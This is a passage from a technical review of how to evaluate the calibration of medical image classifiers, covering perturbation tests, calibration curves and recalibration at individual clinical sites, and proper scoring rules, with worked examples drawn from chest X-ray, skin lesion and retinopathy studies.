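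The training data must also exclude the corruptions used for testing, because otherwise a good result might show only that the network had trained on them. *On the Robustness of Medical Vision-Language Models* (Imam, Marew and Yaqub, 2025) introduces a benchmark with seven corruptions at five severities on five medical datasets, and allows developers to train only on the clean versions.

Next, the analyst chooses the perturbations. *Improving Robustness and Reliability in Medical Image Classification with Latent-Guided Diffusion* (Shen, Huang and colleagues, 2025) defines three, where x is the pixel values of the clean image and x′ is those of the altered one.

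Noise: x′ = x + σε

Lower resolution: x′ = enlarge(shrink(x, w))

Contrast: x′ = x̄ + r(x − x̄)

In the noise formula, ε is a separate draw for each pixel from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and σ sets the standard deviation of the added noise. If pixel values run from 0 for black to 1 for white, σ = 1 makes that standard deviation as large as the whole range. In the resolution formula, w is the factor by which each side of the image shrinks before the image is scaled back to its original size. With w = 4, an image of 224 × 224 pixels shrinks to 56 × 56, a sixteenth as many pixels. In the contrast formula, x̄ is the image's mean pixel value, computed separately for each colour channel, and an r below 1 pulls every pixel towards it. With a mean of 0.5 and r = 0.7, a pixel value of 0.9 becomes 0.78 and a value of 0.1 becomes 0.22.

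Severity levels may not be comparable across types of perturbation, since the third level of blur may damage an image far more than the third level of noise. *A Causally Grounded Taxonomy for Image Degradation Robustness Evaluation* (2026) describes software that puts them on a common scale. The software measures how much each setting changes a small set of reference images, for example with a standard index of image similarity, and then picks the setting closest to each step of the scale. Perturbations at the same step then change images by a similar amount overall, but two images with the same similarity score may have lost different diagnostic details.

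Testing several severities instead of one is also worthwhile. *Evaluating the Impact of Radiographic Noise on Chest X-ray Semantic Segmentation* (2025) simulated noise from realistic low-dose X-rays up to the highest level seen in clinics, and found that segmentation performance did not fall steadily as the noise increased. This result is about task performance, not calibration, but it is a good reason not to assume that calibration worsens steadily either.

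The frozen classifier then classifies every altered image, and the analyst bins the predictions by their new confidence, because that is what a clinician would see. If the classifier's confidence on an X-ray is 0.97 when the image is clean and 0.72 when it is noisy, the prediction moves from the top bin to a middle one. The analyst draws a reliability diagram for each perturbation and severity, then plots ECE against severity, with the clean images at severity zero.

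Altered copies add images but no new patients, so the analyst can get a confidence interval for the rise in ECE by resampling whole patients. Each resampled patient keeps both the clean and the altered images, and the analyst recomputes the difference in ECE for each resample.

### The 1,000 X-rays after noise

Suppose the analyst adds noise to the 1,000 chest X-rays from the clean example.

| Confidence | X-rays when clean | X-rays after noise | Mean confidence after noise | Accuracy after noise | Gap | Gap × share of X-rays |
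|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5–0.6 | 50 | 100 | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.0050 |
| 0.6–0.7 | 50 | 100 | 0.65 | 0.55 | 0.10 | 0.0100 |
| 0.7–0.8 | 100 | 150 | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.15 | 0.0225 |
| 0.8–0.9 | 200 | 250 | 0.85 | 0.64 | 0.21 | 0.0525 |
| 0.9–1.0 | 600 | 400 | 0.96 | 0.75 | 0.21 | 0.0840 |

The last column adds up to an ECE of 0.174, compared with 0.030 on the clean images. Chance can't account for the rise, because a perfectly calibrated classifier would score about 0.020 with these confidences and 0.016 with those from the clean set.

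The classifier became less confident after noise was added, and 200 X-rays dropped out of the top bin. But its mean confidence fell only from 0.887 to 0.829, while its accuracy fell from 0.858 to 0.655. Every point on the new diagram is below the diagonal, so the whole ECE comes from overconfidence. The change is most serious in the top bin, where clinicians are least likely to check the answer. The error rate there rose from 1 in 20 on clean images to 1 in 4 on noisy ones.

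### Summarising many perturbations

A full test produces many ECEs, which researchers summarise in different ways. Suppose the example used the heaviest of three noise levels, and the analyst also tried blur and lower contrast.

| ECE | Mild | Medium | Heavy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | 0.060 | 0.110 | 0.174 |
| Blur | 0.040 | 0.060 | 0.090 |
| Lower contrast | 0.030 | 0.030 | 0.035 |

Reporting ECE at each severity keeps the most information. Here it shows that noise harms calibration the most and lower contrast barely harms it. A table covering 80 altered test sets is hard to read, so Ovadia and colleagues drew a box plot for each severity, showing the median, quartiles and extremes over the 16 corruption types.

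The mean over all nine conditions is 0.070. A single number is convenient for ranking classifiers, but it depends on which perturbations the analyst included. Without the contrast tests, the mean would be 0.089. Tomani and colleagues' average also includes the clean images, which usually lowers it further. A hospital with a noisy scanner would do better to look at the noise results alone.

The change from clean is the ECE on perturbed images minus the ECE on clean ones, which is 0.144 for the heaviest noise. This separates the effect of the perturbation from existing calibration error, but it favors a classifier that was poorly calibrated to begin with. It can also miss a switch from underconfidence to overconfidence. If a classifier is underconfident by 0.05 on clean images and overconfident by 0.05 on noisy ones, its ECE is 0.05 both times and the change is zero. *BRUCE* (2026), a benchmark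 for models that reason about scientific images, uses the absolute value of the change, so it also counts an improvement in calibration as degradation.

The worst case, 0.174, is a sensible figure for a safety check because good calibration on blurred X-rays doesn't help a patient whose X-ray is noisy. It needs a stated limit on severity, since almost any classifier will fail if the analyst adds enough noise. The highest of many estimates also tends to be too high by chance.

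Pooling all the altered images into one reliability diagram can hide large calibration errors. Suppose a classifier makes 1,000 predictions, each with a confidence of 0.8, half on blurred images and half on noisy ones. It is right on 90% of the blurred images and 70% of the noisy ones, so 450 + 350 = 800 predictions are correct. The pooled accuracy is therefore 0.8, the same as the confidence, even though accuracy and confidence differ by 0.1 for each type of image.

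If the bins are the same, pooling the images never gives a higher ECE than the average of the separate ECEs, weighted by the number of images, because gaps in opposite directions cancel within a bin. Even when they don't cancel, the pooled ECE may be wrong for both conditions. Combining the clean and noisy X-rays gives a top bin of 1,000 predictions with an average confidence of 0.966 and an accuracy of 0.87. The gap of 0.096 is far larger than the gap for the clean images and less than half the gap for the noisy ones.

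A pooled diagram is accurate for a clinic that receives the same mixture of images, but an analyst rarely knows that mixture in advance. Plotting a separate curve for each perturbation and marking the worst case is safer.

### A test on tuberculosis X-rays and skin lesions

Shen and colleagues applied this kind of test to LaDiNE, their own method for classifying medical images. LaDiNE is an ensemble of five members, each using features from an early layer of a vision transformer, because they found that noise in an image changes early layers less than later ones. A diffusion model, which turns random values step by step into a prediction, produces 20 predictions per member, and LaDiNE averages all 100. Shen and colleagues set one further parameter, which controls how extreme the final probabilities are, to minimise ECE on clean validation images and kept it fixed for the noisy ones, as the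 protocol requires.

The test sets for LaDiNE were 700 chest X-rays, half showing tuberculosis, and 1,960 images of skin lesions, half of them malignant. On clean X-rays, LaDiNE had an accuracy of 99.90% and an ECE of 0.0030. Under heavy noise (σ = 1), its accuracy fell to 66.33% and its ECE rose to 0.1960. If the 700 predictions were spread evenly over the five bins above 0.5, chance would account for an ECE of only about 0.03, so most of the error under noise is miscalibration.

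LaDiNE's calibration on clean X-rays was a weak guide to its calibration under heavy noise. Its accuracy on the clean images was 99.90%, so a confidence close to 1 for every image would have been almost perfectly calibrated. Shen and colleagues note that the heavy noise makes it difficult to tell healthy X-rays from those with tuberculosis. The labels are still correct, but a well-calibrated classifier should give many of the noisy images a confidence close to 0.5.

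They also tested simpler versions of LaDiNE on the same X-rays.

| | Clean accuracy | Clean ECE | Accuracy under noise | ECE under noise | Rise in ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No diffusion model | 99.71% | 0.3614 | 62.29% | 0.3732 | 0.0118 |
| Normal distribution instead of diffusion model | 98.86% | 0.2331 | 61.43% | 0.2485 | 0.0154 |
| No early-layer features | 99.77% | 0.0031 | 57.42% | 0.2273 | 0.2242 |
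| Full LaDiNE | 99.90% | 0.0030 | 66.33% | 0.1960 | 0.1930 |

The version without a diffusion model would rank best of the four by rise in ECE, although it has the highest ECE on both clean and noisy images. Its ECE rose by only about 0.01, but it went from being almost purely underconfident to being badly overconfident on many images. On clean images it was nearly always right, so its ECE of 0.3614 must come almost entirely from confidence that was too low. On noisy images its accuracy was 62.29%. Mean confidence cannot fall below 0.5, so it can be at most 0.123 below that accuracy. An ECE of 0.3732 is therefore possible only if at least 0.125 of it comes from overconfidence.

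On the skin images, Deep Ensembles, the kind of ensemble that did best in Ovadia and colleagues' tests, had the lowest ECE under heavy noise. But its accuracy was 50%, no better than guessing. A classifier that can no longer tell the classes apart can still have a low ECE if its confidence also falls to about 0.5. Shen and colleagues compare this accuracy with 73.16% for LaDiNE, but their table gives that figure for the milder noise (σ = 0.5). Under the heavy noise, LaDiNE's accuracy was 69.93%, still far better than guessing.

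ResNet-50, a common image network, was 50% accurate on X-rays with either level of noise but 99.86% accurate when Shen and colleagues reduced the contrast by 30%. They published ECEs for heavy noise but not for lower resolution or contrast, so their results show how bad calibration became under heavy noise but not how much perturbation it took for calibration to start failing.

Shen and colleagues' other calibration test used adversarial perturbations, which are a worst case. An attacker uses the network's gradients to find a small change to the pixels that makes the network give the wrong answer. They limited the change to 0.03 per pixel, and under the stronger attacks ResNet-50 got every X-ray wrong. LaDiNE was about 96% accurate under the same attacks. However, they computed the attacks against an underlying network rather than LaDiNE as a whole, so an attack designed for LaDiNE could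 be more effective.

### Medical benchmarks that include calibration

*Trustworthy Medical Segmentation* (2026) notes that medical imaging adopted corruption tests more slowly than the rest of computer vision, and combines such a test with a calibration analysis for software that outlines brain tumours. Many existing tests focus on accuracy. For example, Imam and colleagues' main measure of robustness is a classifier's error rate on corrupted images divided by a reference model's error rate. This ratio doesn't involve confidence. *Beyond Overconfidence* (2025) does examine calibration, and its corruptions for skin images include black corners and printed characters as well as general ones.

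The broadest calibration results come from Lin and colleagues. They compared 15 pretrained encoders, networks that turn an image into a list of features, on photographs of skin lesions and retinas and on chest X-rays. They left each encoder unchanged and trained a logistic regression on its features, so that differences in the results would come from the encoders. They then altered the test images with blur, JPEG compression, lower contrast, cropping and Rician noise (found in MRI scans), each at three severities.

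The rise in ECE varied widely. For LLaVA-Med, a medical image-and-text model, ECE on retinal photographs rose by 0.128 on average but by more than three times as much, 0.418, in the worst condition. On skin images, MedGemma had the highest clean AUC of all the encoders, 0.960, and still separated the classes well under corruption, but its ECE rose by 0.113. On chest X-rays, no encoder's ECE rose by more than 0.038. This smaller rise doesn't necessarily mean that chest X-ray classifiers are more robust, because their ECE is averaged over 14 separate yes-or-no findings, while ECE for skin and retinal images is calculated on the single predicted class.

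Across 43 combinations of encoder and dataset, the loss of AUC and the rise in ECE had a correlation of 0.63. The loss of AUC therefore accounts for only about 40% of the variation in how much calibration worsened (0.63² ≈ 0.4). This is good evidence for measuring calibration directly on perturbed images instead of inferring it from a drop in AUC.

Lin and colleagues' overall ranking combines ECE, loss of AUC under perturbation and two other measures, but leaves out the rise in ECE under perturbation. MedSigLIP ranks second of the 15 encoders even though its ECE on skin images rose by 0.094. Lin and colleagues also state that their perturbations represent poorer image quality, not changes in anatomy, disease or patient population.

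## Second view: draw a calibration curve at every clinical site

Adding noise to X-rays cannot simulate another hospital's patients or the referral habits of their doctors. Statisticians who study clinical prediction models, among them Ben Van Calster, Ewout Steyerberg and Gary Collins, therefore want each site to measure calibration on its own labelled patients. Collins, Dhiman and colleagues (2024) make the general point in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 1)* that an evaluation has to establish a model's accuracy in the populations and settings where clinicians intend to use it.

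### Why one validation is not enough

Van Calster and colleagues argue that no prediction model can be called "validated", because each study covers one group of patients, measured in one way, at one time. One of their examples is the Wang model, which predicts death in hospital from COVID-19 and was tested on 24 groups of patients from 16 countries. On average, the number of deaths was 0.65 times what the model predicted. But the 95% prediction interval, the range expected for a new hospital, ran from 0.23 to 1.89. If the model predicted 100 deaths at a new hospital, the true number could plausibly be anywhere from 23 to 189. A hospital that lowered every prediction by a third to match the average might make its predictions worse.

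Sites can also record the same fact differently. In a study of 2,407 patients with ovarian tumours, the share recorded as using hormonal therapy varied from about 0 to 20%, and researchers attributed a fifth of the variation to the assessing clinician. The clinicians disagreed about what counted as hormonal therapy. Calibration can also get worse if a site measures a patient characteristic more strictly than the developers did.

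Van Calster and colleagues add that good calibration at tens of sites would not guarantee good calibration at the next one. No test can guarantee how a model will perform at a new site, so this proves little by itself. The size of the variation between sites is a better argument for drawing a curve at each one, although a model for a new disease whose treatment is still changing is probably an extreme case.

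### The observed-to-expected ratio, the intercept and the slope

The simplest check is the observed-to-expected (O:E) ratio, which is the number of patients who have the disease divided by the sum of all patients' predicted probabilities. A ratio above 1 means that the probabilities are too low on average. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* applies this ratio to ADNEX, a model that estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant. In a validation study of 894 women, 434 had a malignant tumour, but ADNEX's probabilities added up to about 353, so the O:E ratio was 1.23 (95% interval 1.17 to 1.29).

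The O:E ratio doesn't show whether the error differs between low-risk and high-risk patients. To find out, statisticians fit a logistic regression of the outcome on the predicted probability p:

logit(P(Y = 1)) = a + b × logit(p), where logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p)).

The logit is the logarithm of the odds. A well-calibrated model has an intercept a of 0 and a slope b of 1.

Suppose a is 0 and b is 0.5. A predicted probability of 0.9 means odds of 9 to 1. Halving the logit takes the square root of the odds, which gives 3 to 1, so the actual risk is 0.75. A predicted 0.1 means odds of 1 to 9, which become 1 to 3, or a risk of 0.25. A prediction of 0.5 stays the same. The model's probabilities are therefore too extreme, which is typical of a model that has overfitted its training data. A slope above 1 means the probabilities are too close to the middle.

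Statisticians estimate the intercept in a separate fit, with the slope fixed at 1. If they fitted the slope and intercept together, the intercept would describe only patients with a predicted probability of 0.5, where the logit is zero. Suppose the model with a slope of 0.5 gives 900 patients a probability of 0.1 and 100 a probability of 0.9. Then 225 + 75 = 300 of the 1,000 patients have the disease, while the predictions add up to 90 + 90 = 180. The joint fit gives an intercept of 0, as if the predictions were right on average. With the slope fixed at 1, the fit finds the intercept that makes the corrected probabilities add up to 300, which is 0.97.

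ADNEX had an intercept of 0.81 and a slope of 0.93 (95% interval 0.83 to 1.05). The spread of its probabilities was about right, but its predicted odds were too low by a factor of about 2.25 (the exponential of 0.81). Correcting the intercept alone would turn a prediction of 10% into one of 20%.

Prevalence doesn't always predict the direction of the error. Van Calster and colleagues (2019) describe a model for obstructive coronary artery disease. The disease was present in 31% of the patients used to develop the model and 44% of those in Innsbruck, where other researchers tested it. Higher prevalence would normally make the predictions too low, but they were too high and too extreme, with an intercept of −1.04 and a slope of 0.63. Correcting for prevalence alone would have moved the probabilities in the wrong direction.

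### The smooth calibration curve

A calibration curve can show patterns that an intercept and a slope don't show. Many statisticians draw it with loess, which resembles kernel smoothing but fits a small regression around each predicted probability instead of taking an average. The analyst then shades a 95% interval around the curve. The interval is wide where few patients received similar predictions. For ADNEX, the curve was above the diagonal almost everywhere, so the model underestimated risk at nearly every level.

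The integrated calibration index (ICI) is the average distance between the patients' predicted probabilities and the curve. For ADNEX it was 0.094, close to the binned ECE of 0.091.

### Four levels of calibration

Van Calster and colleagues distinguish four levels of calibration. The O:E ratio or the intercept is enough to check the first, mean calibration. The second, weak calibration, also requires a slope of 1, which means that on average the probabilities are neither too extreme nor too close to the overall risk. Checking the third, moderate calibration, requires the whole curve. None of these tools can check the fourth, strong calibration, which concerns every combination of patient characteristics.

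A model can reach weak calibration and still be wrong at every probability it gives. Suppose it predicts a probability of 0.1 for 100 patients, 0.5 for another 100 and 0.9 for a third 100, and that 15, 40 and 95 of them, respectively, have the disease. The total is 150, as predicted, and the errors at the two ends balance, so the intercept is exactly 0 and the slope exactly 1. Only the curve shows that the predicted risk is too low at both ends and too high in the middle.

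Checking strong calibration would take an unrealistic number of patients. Ten yes-or-no characteristics have 1,024 combinations. With 200 sick and 200 healthy patients per combination, the study would need more than 400,000 people, and an image contains far more information than ten characteristics.

Strong calibration also requires a fully correct model, and developers often fail to achieve even weak calibration, which is much easier. Ebrahim (2026), in *Tabular foundation models are not a shortcut to calibrated clinical risk prediction*, simulated patients with known true risks and developed models on samples of 3,000. With penalised logistic regression and two pretrained networks, 63% to 83% of the samples produced a weakly calibrated model when the disease rate was 10% or 30%, but only 35% to 50% did when it was 3%. The criteria were strict, with a tolerance of 0.1 for the intercept and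 slope. However, each model was tested on new patients from the same population it was developed on, which is an easier test than using patients from a new hospital.

### The 2025 guidance

In December 2025, *The Lancet Digital Health* published *Evaluation of performance measures in predictive artificial intelligence models*, guidance by Van Calster, Collins and colleagues. It assesses 32 measures against two criteria. The first is that the measure is "proper", meaning that no wrong set of probabilities can be expected to score better than the correct one. The second is that it either describes only statistical performance or correctly weighs the consequences of wrong decisions. Seventeen measures meet both criteria and fourteen meet one. The F1 score, a popular summary in machine learning, meets neither.

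ADNEX shows why the first criterion matters, because judging the model by accuracy would have meant rejecting a recalibration that improved its probabilities. When Van Calster and colleagues recalibrated it on the 894 women, its Brier score improved from 0.133 to 0.118, but its accuracy at a 10% decision threshold fell from 79% to 69%.

The guidance calls four items essential to report: the AUC, a calibration plot, a measure of clinical utility such as net benefit, and a plot of the predicted probabilities for patients with and without the disease. A table in the preprint *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* rates the calibration measures as follows.

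| Measure | Rating | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Calibration plot | Recommended | By far the most insightful, especially when smoothed; at a new site it should show uncertainty |
| O:E ratio | Neither inadvisable nor essential | Easy to interpret, but only a partial assessment |
| Intercept and slope | Neither inadvisable nor essential | Harder to interpret, and also partial |
| ECE and ICI | Neither inadvisable nor essential | Conceal the nature and direction of miscalibration |

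The guidance therefore doesn't reject ECE, but it recommends also showing readers the plot that ECE summarizes. If anything, the preprint rates ECE too highly. It classes ECE as strictly proper, which it defines as meaning that only the correct probabilities achieve the best expected score. But a model that gives every patient the prevalence also has an expected gap of zero, apart from chance.

The ADNEX results also show the effect of chance. After recalibration, the ECE was 0.017, below its 95% interval of 0.019 to 0.050. The interval came from resampling the patients, which adds noise, and noise tends to raise ECE.

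### How many patients a site needs

The usual sample-size rule counts patients in the smaller outcome group, which for most diseases is the group with the disease. *Substantial effective sample sizes were required for external validation studies* (Vergouwe, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2005) suggested at least 100 patients with the disease and 100 without, based on the power to detect a change in performance. For example, detecting a fall in AUC from 0.83 to 0.73 required 81 to 106 patients with the outcome. *Sample size considerations for the external validation of a multivariable prognostic model* (Collins, Ogundimu and Altman, 2015) tested six published models by resampling a large dataset, and recommended at least 100 events (patients with the outcome) and ideally 200 or more. For a precise curve, Van Calster and colleagues cite a minimum of 200 patients with the disease and 200 without.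 They consider it defensible to report only the intercept and slope for smaller samples.

A formula in Sadatsafavi, Gustafson and Riley (2026), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models*, shows what these numbers mean in practice. The variance of the logarithm of the O:E ratio is approximately

(1 − disease rate) / number of events.

At a disease rate of 10%, the 95% interval for a measured O:E ratio of 1 would be 0.83 to 1.20 with 100 events and 0.88 to 1.14 with 200. So even a study that meets the lower rule could miss an error of nearly 20% in the average risk. The curve is even less certain, because each part of it depends mostly on patients with similar predictions.

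Finding 200 events takes 2,000 patients at a disease rate of 10% and 20,000 at 1%. Many sites can't reach these numbers. The 200-plus-200 rule requires at least 400 patients, whatever the death rate. The median group in the COVID-19 study had 283, so at least half of the groups were too small.

Newer methods calculate the sample size from the precision the analyst wants. According to *How to develop, externally validate, and update multinomial prediction models* (2023), the analyst specifies inputs such as the expected prevalence, the spread of the model's predictions and the target standard error. However, in *Methodological guidance for the evaluation and updating of clinical prediction models*, Binuya, Engelhardt and colleagues (2022) reviewed 70 guidance papers and found that such calculations were still lacking for machine-learning models.

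### Recalibrating with local labels

If the curve is off the diagonal, a site can use the same labelled patients to correct the probabilities. The simplest correction adds an intercept to every logit and leaves the slope at 1. Logistic recalibration estimates both the intercept and the slope. For a two-class classifier, temperature scaling is the special case in which the intercept is 0 and the slope is 1 divided by the temperature. Because it has no intercept to adjust, it can't correct risks that are all too high or all too low.

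Neither correction changes the ranking of patients as long as the slope is positive, so the AUC stays the same. Refitting re-estimates the effect of every patient characteristic. *One Goodness-of-Fit Test Is Not Enough* (2026) explains that this is sometimes necessary because no correction of the model's output can fix wrong relative risks between patients with different characteristics.

Binuya and colleagues report that refitting needs a larger sample than recalibration, but they don't say how many events each method needs. The evidence supports rough figures for both.

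| Correction | What it repairs | Local data |
|---|---|---|
| Intercept only | Risks too high or too low overall | About 100 events for an average risk within 20%, by the O:E formula |
| Intercept and slope | Also risks that are too extreme or too timid | At least 500 patients, according to Ebrahim; about 95 and 275 events in two real datasets |
| Refitting | Also changed effects of single characteristics | As for a new model: 323 to 1,845 patients by a standard rule in Ebrahim's simulations, which used eight characteristics |

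In those two datasets, the rate of death or dependency after a stroke fell from 80% in the source population to 55% in the target population, and the rate of sepsis rose from 4.9% to 19%. Logistic recalibration on 500 local patients reduced the ICI from at least 0.20 to about 0.02 in the stroke data, and from at least 0.12 to about 0.03 in the sepsis data. Ebrahim studied patient records, but logistic recalibration needs only each patient's predicted probability and outcome, so a hospital can also apply it to an image classifier.

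Recalibration overfits when it uses too few patients. Suppose a model is perfectly calibrated with an average predicted risk of 10%, and a hospital recalibrates its intercept on 100 patients. In about four samples out of ten, chance alone will produce 7 or fewer events, or 13 or more. The hospital would then cut or raise the average predicted risk by at least 30%, even though the model was right. In one of Ebrahim's simulations, recalibrating a pretrained network on 100 patients raised its true ICI from 0.015 to 0.035. Recalibrating on 500 patients still did some harm when the model had been trained on 3,000 patients from the same population, because there was little error to correct. Isotonic regression, which is more flexible, did worst at both sample sizes.

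Refitting carries the greatest risk. Steyerberg, Borsboom and colleagues (2004), in *Validation and updating of predictive logistic regression models*, preferred simple corrections and advised refitting only with relatively large samples and shrinkage, which pulls the new coefficients back towards their recalibrated values. *Comparison of dynamic updating strategies for clinical prediction models* updated a model repeatedly over time and found that refitting never did better than recalibration and often needed much more data to do as well. One safeguard, from Vergouwe, Nieboer and colleagues in *A closed testing procedure to select an appropriate method*, is to compare the possible corrections statistically and pick the simplest one that clearly improves the fit. But Binuya and colleagues found no updating guidance for deep neural networks, where refitting could mean retraining millions of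 weights.

A site also has to test the corrected model on new patients. ADNEX had an O:E ratio of 1, an intercept of 0 and a slope of 1 after recalibration, but logistic recalibration guarantees these values on the patients used to fit it.

### Late, missing and altered labels

The approach depends on labels, and some sites get them late or never. If a clinic sees 200 suitable patients a month and 5% have the disease, collecting 200 cases takes 20 months. For a model that predicts ten-year risk, the site must wait ten years to observe the full outcome.

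Selective labels can be worse than late ones. Suppose a classifier gives 1,000 skin lesions a probability of 0.1, and 100 of them are melanomas. Dermatologists biopsy the 300 that look most suspicious and find 60 melanomas. The other 40 go unrecorded. A curve based on the biopsies would show an observed risk of 20% at a predicted risk of 10%, and recalibration would double a probability that was already correct. To avoid this, the hospital would have to follow up the other 700 lesions, or at least a random sample of them.

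Using a model can also change the outcomes it predicts. If doctors treat the patients it flags and prevent half of the deaths, a correct prediction of 30% will look too high because only 15% of those patients die. Recalibration would then lower the predictions, and doctors might stop treating patients who need treatment. Van Calster and colleagues call this a particularly difficult topic, because nobody observes what would have happened without treatment. Binuya and colleagues found no guidance on updating a model in this situation.

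Supporters of perturbation tests can also object that site checks come too late, after patients have depended on the classifier. This is true of monitoring, but Van Calster and colleagues also recommend a local validation study before a site starts using a model. A hospital can run the frozen classifier on stored images from past patients whose diagnoses it knows, without the results affecting anyone's care. The labels may still be selective, but treatment decisions based on the classifier can't have altered them.

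The objection is stronger for later changes. A hospital that buys a new scanner has no archive of labelled images from it, and the existing calibration curve was drawn from the old scanner's images. Until new diagnoses arrive, it has to rely on perturbation tests or on methods that estimate calibration without labels.

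## Third view: judge calibration together with accuracy and error ranking

Perturbation tests and site-by-site calibration curves both measure how closely a classifier's probabilities match observed frequencies. But a classifier can match them perfectly and still be useless. Suppose half of a clinic's patients have a disease, and a classifier gives every patient a disease probability of 0.5. Its ECE is 0, although its output is the same for sick and healthy patients. A second classifier gives half of the patients 0.9 and the rest 0.1, but the true rates in these groups are 0.8 and 0.2. It is right for 80% of patients, but its ECE is 0.10. A clinic that chose by ECE would pick the first classifier. Similarly, in Shen and colleagues' test on noisy skin images, the method with the lowest ECE was right only 50% of the time.

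Reporting accuracy alongside ECE only partly solves the problem. If a classifier is right 80% of the time, its developers can replace every confidence with 0.8. The predictions and accuracy stay the same and the ECE falls to zero, but nobody can use the confidences to tell doubtful predictions from safe ones. Chidambaram and Ge (2024) show in *Reassessing How to Compare and Improve the Calibration of Machine Learning Models* that trivial corrections can look state-of-the-art when researchers report only calibration and accuracy.

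Researchers who hold the third view agree that ECE is not enough but disagree about what to add. Some recommend a proper scoring rule, such as the Brier score, which combines calibration and discrimination in one number. Others recommend measuring how well confidence separates right predictions from wrong ones, because a hospital can send the doubtful cases to a doctor if the separation is good.

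### Proper scores

A score compares predicted probabilities with the outcome. Let S(P, y) be the score for predicting the probabilities P when the outcome is y, with lower scores better, and let s(P, Q) be its average when outcomes follow the probabilities Q. The score is proper if s(P, Q) ≥ s(Q, Q) for every P and Q, so that no prediction does better on average than the true probabilities. It is strictly proper if every other prediction does worse on average.

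The Brier score for one patient is the squared difference between the disease probability and the outcome (1 for ill, 0 for healthy). If the true risk is q and the classifier predicts p, the average score is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The last term doesn't depend on the prediction, and (p − q)² is smallest only when p equals q, so the Brier score is strictly proper.

Some reasonable-looking scores, such as the average absolute difference between prediction and outcome, are not proper. If the true risk is 0.2, this average is 0.32 for a prediction of 0.2 but only 0.20 for a prediction of 0. A developer who chose models by this score would favour those that predict zero risk for every low-risk patient.

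The log score, or negative log-likelihood, is also strictly proper. It is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the classifier gave to the actual outcome. If the classifier gives a disease a probability of 0.01 and the patient has it, the log score is 4.6 and the Brier score is 0.98. The Brier score can't exceed 1 for a yes-or-no question, but the log score has no upper limit, so a few confident mistakes can dominate the average.

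### The three parts of the Brier score

Murphy, whose reliability diagrams for weather forecasts date from the 1970s, split the Brier score into three parts:

Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty.

To compute them, the analyst groups the N patients by predicted probability. Group k has n_k patients, a predicted probability p_k and an observed disease rate o_k, and o is the disease rate among all patients. Then

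reliability = Σ (n_k / N) × (p_k − o_k)²

resolution = Σ (n_k / N) × (o_k − o)²

uncertainty = o(1 − o).

Reliability is the average squared distance from the diagonal of the reliability diagram, so lower is better, despite the name. Resolution measures how far the groups' disease rates spread around the overall rate, so it is zero if the classifier doesn't separate patients at all. Uncertainty depends only on prevalence and is highest when half of the patients are ill. The three parts add up exactly only when all patients in a group received the same prediction. Bins that mix slightly different predictions leave a small remainder.

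The table applies the formulas to the balanced clinic, and adds a classifier that gives the same two groups their true rates.

| Predictions | ECE | Reliability | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 for everyone | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 or 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0.17 |
| 0.8 or 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0.16 |

The overconfident classifier has a much better (lower) Brier score than the one that always outputs 0.5, because miscalibration adds only 0.01 to its score while resolution subtracts 0.09. It is also easier to correct. The clinic can replace its outputs of 0.9 with 0.8 and 0.1 with 0.2, but no adjustment to a constant output of 0.5 will separate sick patients from healthy ones.

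### Calibration errors derived from proper scores

In *Better Uncertainty Calibration via Proper Scores for Classification and Beyond*, Gruber and Buettner (2022) extend this split to other proper scores and use it to define calibration error. For each prediction, they take the average score of the predicted probabilities and subtract the average score that the true frequencies among patients with that prediction would have received. They call the average of this difference over all patients a proper calibration error. For the Brier score, this error is the reliability term. If the score is strictly proper, the error is zero only when the classifier's full set of class probabilities is calibrated.

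ECE doesn't have this property. Gruber and Buettner prove that if a classifier's strictly proper calibration error is zero, its class-wise error and ECE are also zero, but that those two can be zero when the strictly proper error is large. In a case they construct, ECE and class-wise error are both zero while the square root of the Brier-based calibration error is at least √(0.99 − 1/n) for n classes, or 0.94 for ten.

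The choice of score affects which errors look serious. If a classifier predicts a 0.1% risk of a disease when the true risk is 1%, the Brier-based error is 0.00008, slightly less than the 0.0001 for predicting 50% when the true risk is 51%. Under the log score, the tenfold underestimate is about 70 times worse than the one-point error near 50%. An analyst worried about missing rare diseases has good reason to report the log score too.

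Proper calibration errors are hard to estimate because few patients receive exactly the same prediction, so the true frequency for each prediction is unknown. Gruber and Buettner suggest using an upper limit instead. Resolution can't exceed uncertainty, so reliability can't exceed the Brier score, which an analyst can calculate without bins. They prove that the limit approaches the true error as accuracy approaches 100%. For less accurate classifiers, the limit can be far above the true error. For the overconfident classifier in the table, the limit is 0.17 and the true error is 0.01.

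The Brier score is more useful for measuring an improvement in calibration. If a correction never gives two different predictions the same new value, it leaves resolution unchanged, so any change in the Brier score comes from calibration. In the table, correcting 0.9 and 0.1 to 0.8 and 0.2 lowers the Brier score by 0.01, which equals the reliability term. Temperature scaling and logistic recalibration with a positive slope meet this condition. Isotonic regression doesn't, because it can give patients with different predictions the same new value. Gruber and Buettner describe an extreme case, a correction for two-class problems that preserves accuracy and calibrates the classifier but leaves only two possible predictions.

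They tested the idea on networks that classify everyday photographs. They applied temperature scaling and two more flexible corrections, then measured the improvement on test sets of different sizes. The improvement measured by ECE and the other common estimators depended on the number of test images, and on small test sets these estimators sometimes indicated that a correction had made calibration worse. The improvement measured by the square root of the Brier score stayed stable, which is useful for a hospital that has only a few hundred labelled cases and wants to know whether recalibration helped.

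### A benchmark on diabetic retinopathy

In *How well do frozen foundation models transfer?*, Poyrazer, Yağcı and Erten (2026) give a medical example in which ECE and the Brier score favour different models. Doctors grade diabetic retinopathy, which is retinal damage caused by diabetes, from 0 (none) to 4. The main task was to detect grades 2 to 4, which call for referral to a specialist.

Poyrazer and colleagues compared three pretrained encoders. MedSigLIP was pretrained on more than 33 million medical image-text pairs, RETFound on about 1.6 million retinal images, and EfficientNet-B0 on everyday photographs. They kept each encoder frozen and trained only a small network of the same design on top of it. The training data were 3,662 retinal photographs from a hospital in India, of which 40.6% showed retinopathy that needed referral. They used five-fold cross-validation, in which each photograph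 serves as test data for a network trained on other photographs.

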